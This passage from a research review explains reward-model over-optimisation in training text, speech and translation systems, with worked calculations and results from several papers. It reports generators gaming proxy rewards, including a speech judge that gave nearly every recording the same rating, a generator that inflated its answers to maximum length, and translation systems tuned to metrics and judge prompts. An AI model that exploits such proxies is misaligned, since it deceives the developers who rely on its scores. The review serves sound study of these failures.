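where $\pi$ is the generator in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution makes each output's probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the fault earns 7 extra points, faulty outputs become about 1,100 times more likely relative to the rest ($e^7$), and their share rises from 0.1% to about half. Raising $\lambda$ to 2 keeps the share near 3%, but it also holds back real improvements.

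Shen and colleagues saw a simple case of this when they trained their speech judge, GSRM, with reinforcement learning. They gave GSRM a higher reward the closer its rating was to the listeners' average. GSRM learned to give nearly every recording the same rating, which avoids large errors, and the correlation between its ratings and the listeners' fell from 0.249 to 0.012.

### Quality that rises and then falls

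*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the standard account of over-optimisation. Asking people to rate every output would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised generators against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score typically rose and then fell.

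They measured optimisation by the distance $d = \sqrt{KL}$ between the new distribution of outputs and the original one. For best-of-$n$ selection this needs no experiment. If a share $u$ of outputs score lower than a given output, selection makes that output $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the selected outputs gives

$$KL = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

if no two outputs have the same score. For $n = 16$ this is 2.77 - 0.94 = 1.84, so $d$ is 1.35. For $n = 1{,}000$, $d$ is only 2.43.

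The large model's score followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the score's errors reduce that gain. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, selecting the best of 16 outputs raises quality by 0.90 points. The gain peaks at 1.00 when $d$ is 2, or about 147 outputs per prompt, and falls to 0.75 by 22,000 outputs. In experiments, larger reward models and more training comparisons raised the peak.

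The large reward model was only a stand-in for people, but in 2020 Stiennon and colleagues had already found the same rise and fall when human labellers judged summaries. Later work showed that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test predicts the results of training a generator on that model less well than one might expect.

### Accuracy and what follows from it

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' accuracy with their usefulness for both methods. In most of the benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The benchmark covers areas such as factual errors, mathematics and safety, but not naturalness.

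In best-of-16 selection, 113 reward models each chose from the same generator's answers to questions from seven standard tests. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the results of its choices was 0.87, so benchmark accuracy predicted selection results well, at least for tasks of this kind. The tests scored the answers automatically, without human judges.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, higher benchmark accuracy made little difference among well-matched reward models. Malik and colleagues trained one generator with 17 reward models and scored it on nine automatic tests. The generator averaged 54.1 at the start and could reach 60.3 by learning directly from preference data. The well-matched reward models all brought it to about 60.3, though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5.

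Malik and colleagues found that matching the reward model to the generator mattered more than the reward model's accuracy. The generator was built on one version of Llama 3.1, and reward models built on another version worked much worse. Some of these were among the most accurate but hardly improved the generator. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning. They therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top reward model rather than use the model itself.

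One likely reason for the difference is that best-of-16 selection leaves the generator unchanged, while reinforcement learning keeps changing it so that it produces outputs unlike those in the benchmark. But the experiment can't show how long agreement lasts, because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from training, so a generator that improved and then collapsed would still look good.

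### An accurate score that teaches slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. If every likely output gets almost the same score, training does little to favour one over another. Razin and colleagues measure this spread with reward variance, the average squared distance between an output's score and the generator's average score for the same prompt.

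Take a generator that gives three replies equally often, and two invented scores for them.

| Reply | True quality | Narrow score | Wide score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.5 |

The narrow score orders all three pairs correctly, but its variance is only 0.00007. The wide score has B and C the wrong way round, so its accuracy is 67%, but its variance is 0.17. In the simplest form of training, each step changes a reply's logit, the number that sets its probability, in proportion to

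$$p \times (\text{score} - \text{average score})$$

where $p$ is the reply's current probability. After one step of size 1, the narrow score has raised the probability of A from 33.3% to 33.4%, and the wide score has raised it to 39.0%. Average quality goes from 0.500 to 0.501 with the narrow score and to 0.530 with the wide one.

The wide score's mistake is harmless in the long run because it still ranks A first. If it had swapped A and B instead, the result would have been a small example of over-optimisation, with quality rising at first and then falling back to 0.5 as the generator settled on B.

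Multiplying the narrow score by 50 would solve the problem here, and developers usually rescale rewards. But rescaling helps less when a score separates some outputs well and others badly. For example, a speech score might put robotic voices far below good ones but rate all the good ones almost alike. A poor generator trained on that score could improve quickly, while a good one might hardly improve. Razin and colleagues prove that, for this reason, the best reward model can differ from one generator to another. This may also explain part of the mismatch that Malik and colleagues found.

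They also prove a lower limit on training time, which grows with the variance to the power of -1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore raises the limit tenfold. The proofs assume exact values that real training can only estimate, and some also treat each output's probability as separately adjustable. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory. In some cases, training on a substitute reward with higher variance worked better than training on the true reward.

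### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Two judge models can also agree with people equally often but for different reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who says a presentation went terribly and gets two replies, a kind one with bullet points and a clinical one. A judge that prefers the first for its bullet points makes the right choice, but a generator trained on its verdicts could learn to add bullet points instead of kindness.

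Lai and colleagues compared two judges on three benchmarks. When a judge chose correctly, they used Gemini 3 Pro to check whether the judge's explanation matched a reference explanation.

| Benchmark | Measure | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Correct choices | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | Correct choices with wrong reasons | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | Correct choices | 87.9% | 88.5% |
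| RewardBench 2, as pairs | Correct choices with wrong reasons | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | Correct choices | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| PPE-Preference | Correct choices with wrong reasons | 36.9% | 62.4% |

They then used each judge to train the same generator, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the generator kept improving on tests of mathematics, science, coding and conversation. With RRM-32B, the generator's average result collapsed. They assessed the final outputs with automatic tests only, not human raters.

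Over seven such runs, the judges' accuracy correlated with the generator's final results at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. The share of choices that were correct and made for the right reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. But the run with RRM-32B strongly influences these figures. Without it, the published results for the other six give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for correct choices made for the right reasons. Accuracy thus predicted the results fairly well among six closely related judges, but it did not predict the collapse.

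Lai and colleagues also trained judges by rewarding a correct choice only if the judge's reasons matched the reference explanation. Training with a 14-billion-parameter judge of this kind raised a generator's average score from 53.9 to 61.7, compared with 59.4 for a judge trained on choices alone. This supports checking the reasons, but Gemini wrote or compiled the reference explanations and also checked the matches in the benchmark, so a judge could do well by reasoning as Gemini does.

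Improvement in one area can also hide losses in another. When the judge was an 8-billion-parameter model trained on choices alone, the generator's score rose from 72.8 to 84.3 on WildBench, a test of general conversation, but fell from 67.6 to 58.3 on a mathematics competition.

### Translation systems and the metrics that rank them

Teams that enter the yearly WMT translation evaluation can tune their systems to well-known metrics, so the competition tests whether those metrics still agree with human judgement outside the laboratory. In 2025 the organisers published a preliminary automatic ranking, which for most languages combined three metrics trained on human ratings with two judge models, GPT-4.1 and Command A. They warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that some systems had been optimised for these scores, and that some teams had used the judge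 prompt directly as a reward.

People then rated the leading systems in half of the language pairs. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that professional annotators marked translation errors, using MQM for two language pairs and error span annotation for the rest. The automatic scores still had some influence because they partly determined which 18 or so systems people rated in each language pair, so a system selected because of tuning could take the place of a better one.

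The automatic scores disagreed even before the human ratings. For English to Egyptian Arabic, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first overall and was first or equal first on all three trained metrics, but it was only seventh on GPT-4.1's scores. Command A and CommandA-WMT, the version of it entered in the competition, show a similar split.

| Automated score, English to Egyptian Arabic | Command A | CommandA-WMT |
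|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 0.533 | 0.621 |
| xCOMET | 0.238 | 0.311 |
| MetricX-24 (closer to 0 is better) | -8.5 | -7.0 |
| Command A as judge | 75.8 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 80.0 | 75.4 |

The competition version gained on every score except GPT-4.1's. This could be a sign of tuning, or the trained metrics may not have penalised the many translations that were in the wrong variety of Arabic. For English to Czech, where this problem doesn't arise, CommandA-WMT beat Command A on all five scores. Another system, Laniqo, shows a clearer warning sign in Czech, where it came second on xCOMET but 30th or lower on GPT-4.1's score.

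Tuned systems seem to have lost places when people rated them. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems unlikely to have been tuned to metrics, COMET22's agreement with the human ranking rose, while GPT-4.1's fell slightly. This evidence is indirect because the excluded systems may have differed in other ways, and an average over many systems doesn't show how far any one of them fell. Tuning also can't fully explain COMET22's weaker agreement, since it remained well behind GPT-4.1 without those systems.

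### Training that people judged a success

Zhang and colleagues trained the judge in *SpeechJudge* on human choices between speech clips, then used it both to select outputs and to train a generator. For selection, a speech generator read each text 100 times, using texts that were hard to pronounce or mixed Chinese with English. Listeners tended to find the reading the judge rated highest more natural than a randomly chosen one, and the judge that wrote out its reasoning did better than the Bradley–Terry model. The listeners were speech researchers with at least two years' experience, whereas the choices used to train the judge came from hired raters.

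The team trained a small new generator whose speech was not in the judge's data. They compared four versions of direct preference optimisation, which trains a generator to make the better output of a pair more likely and the worse one less likely. The same kind of expert listeners compared each trained generator with the original.

| Source of the preferences | Recordings with the right words | Naturalness compared with the original |
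|---|---|---|
| No further training | 84% | 0.00 |
| Existing pairs chosen for intelligibility | 87% | 0.18 ± 0.07 |
| Human choices from *SpeechJudge* | 91% | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Judge's choices between existing pairs | 91% | 0.21 ± 0.12 |
| Judge's choices between new outputs during training | 90% | 0.25 ± 0.09 |

All four versions sounded more natural than the original, so the judge was good enough to train on. But the margins overlap, and the test doesn't show that training with the judge improved naturalness more than training on the intelligibility pairs did. Some of the gain in naturalness may also have come from getting more words right.

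Shen and colleagues got a much clearer result when they used GSRM to train a conversational speech model on 9,200 spoken prompts. The model gave four responses to each prompt, and the reward was the average of GSRM's ratings for qualities such as intonation and pacing, plus a rating for how simple and conversational the wording was. Human raters then compared the trained model with the original on 50 new prompts, with five raters for each pair of responses. The trained model won on naturalness for 82% of the prompts, lost on 12% and tied on 6%. It also won more often than it lost on tone, pacing and intonation.

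The difference between 41 wins and 6 losses is too large to be explained by chance. GSRM agreed only moderately with listeners on single recordings, but its random errors probably partly cancelled out over thousands of prompts. The result suggests that its consistent errors did not outweigh the improvement. The raters compared only the original and final models, so it is unknown whether quality peaked earlier in training or would have kept rising with more training.

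For text, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, built PrefBERT, a small model that compares an answer with a reference and predicts a human rating from 1 to 5. They trained four copies of a 3-billion-parameter generator, each with a different reward: PrefBERT, ROUGE-L, BERTScore (which compares word meanings with a reference) and GRM-llama-3B, a reward model about 20 times PrefBERT's size. Four of the paper's authors rated answers to 150 prompts without knowing which generator had written them, and GPT-4 rated answers to the full test set.

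| Reward used in training | Average words per answer | GPT-4's average rating | People's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 194 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| PrefBERT | 258 | 3.98 | 3.36 |
| GRM-llama-3B | 710 | 3.99 | 2.55 |
| BERTScore | 180 | 3.49 | 3.23 |
| ROUGE-L | 182 | 3.37 | 3.31 |

The generator trained with GRM-llama-3B was clearly over-optimised. Its reward rose with the length of its answers, and by training step 60 it was writing up to the maximum length. People rated it well below the original generator, but GPT-4 gave it the highest rating in the table. A developer who checked only with GPT-4 would have missed the failure.

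PrefBERT's success is more modest. The generator trained with it has a reported overall human rating of 3.36, which must be a mistake, because people gave it 3.5 or more on each of the three datasets that make up the total. Either figure puts it ahead of the other trained generators. But when the authors ranked the answers instead of rating them, its overall win rate was almost the same as that of the generator trained with ROUGE-L (17.4% against 17.1%).

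Li and colleagues looked at 26 answers that people had preferred to the original generator's and found that these answers followed instructions better and sounded less mechanical. Training also raised the share of answers with structured formatting from 29% to 81%, and the annotators often found the formatted answers easier to read. To find out how much of the improvement was in the writing itself, the team could remove the formatting from both sets of answers and ask new raters to compare them.
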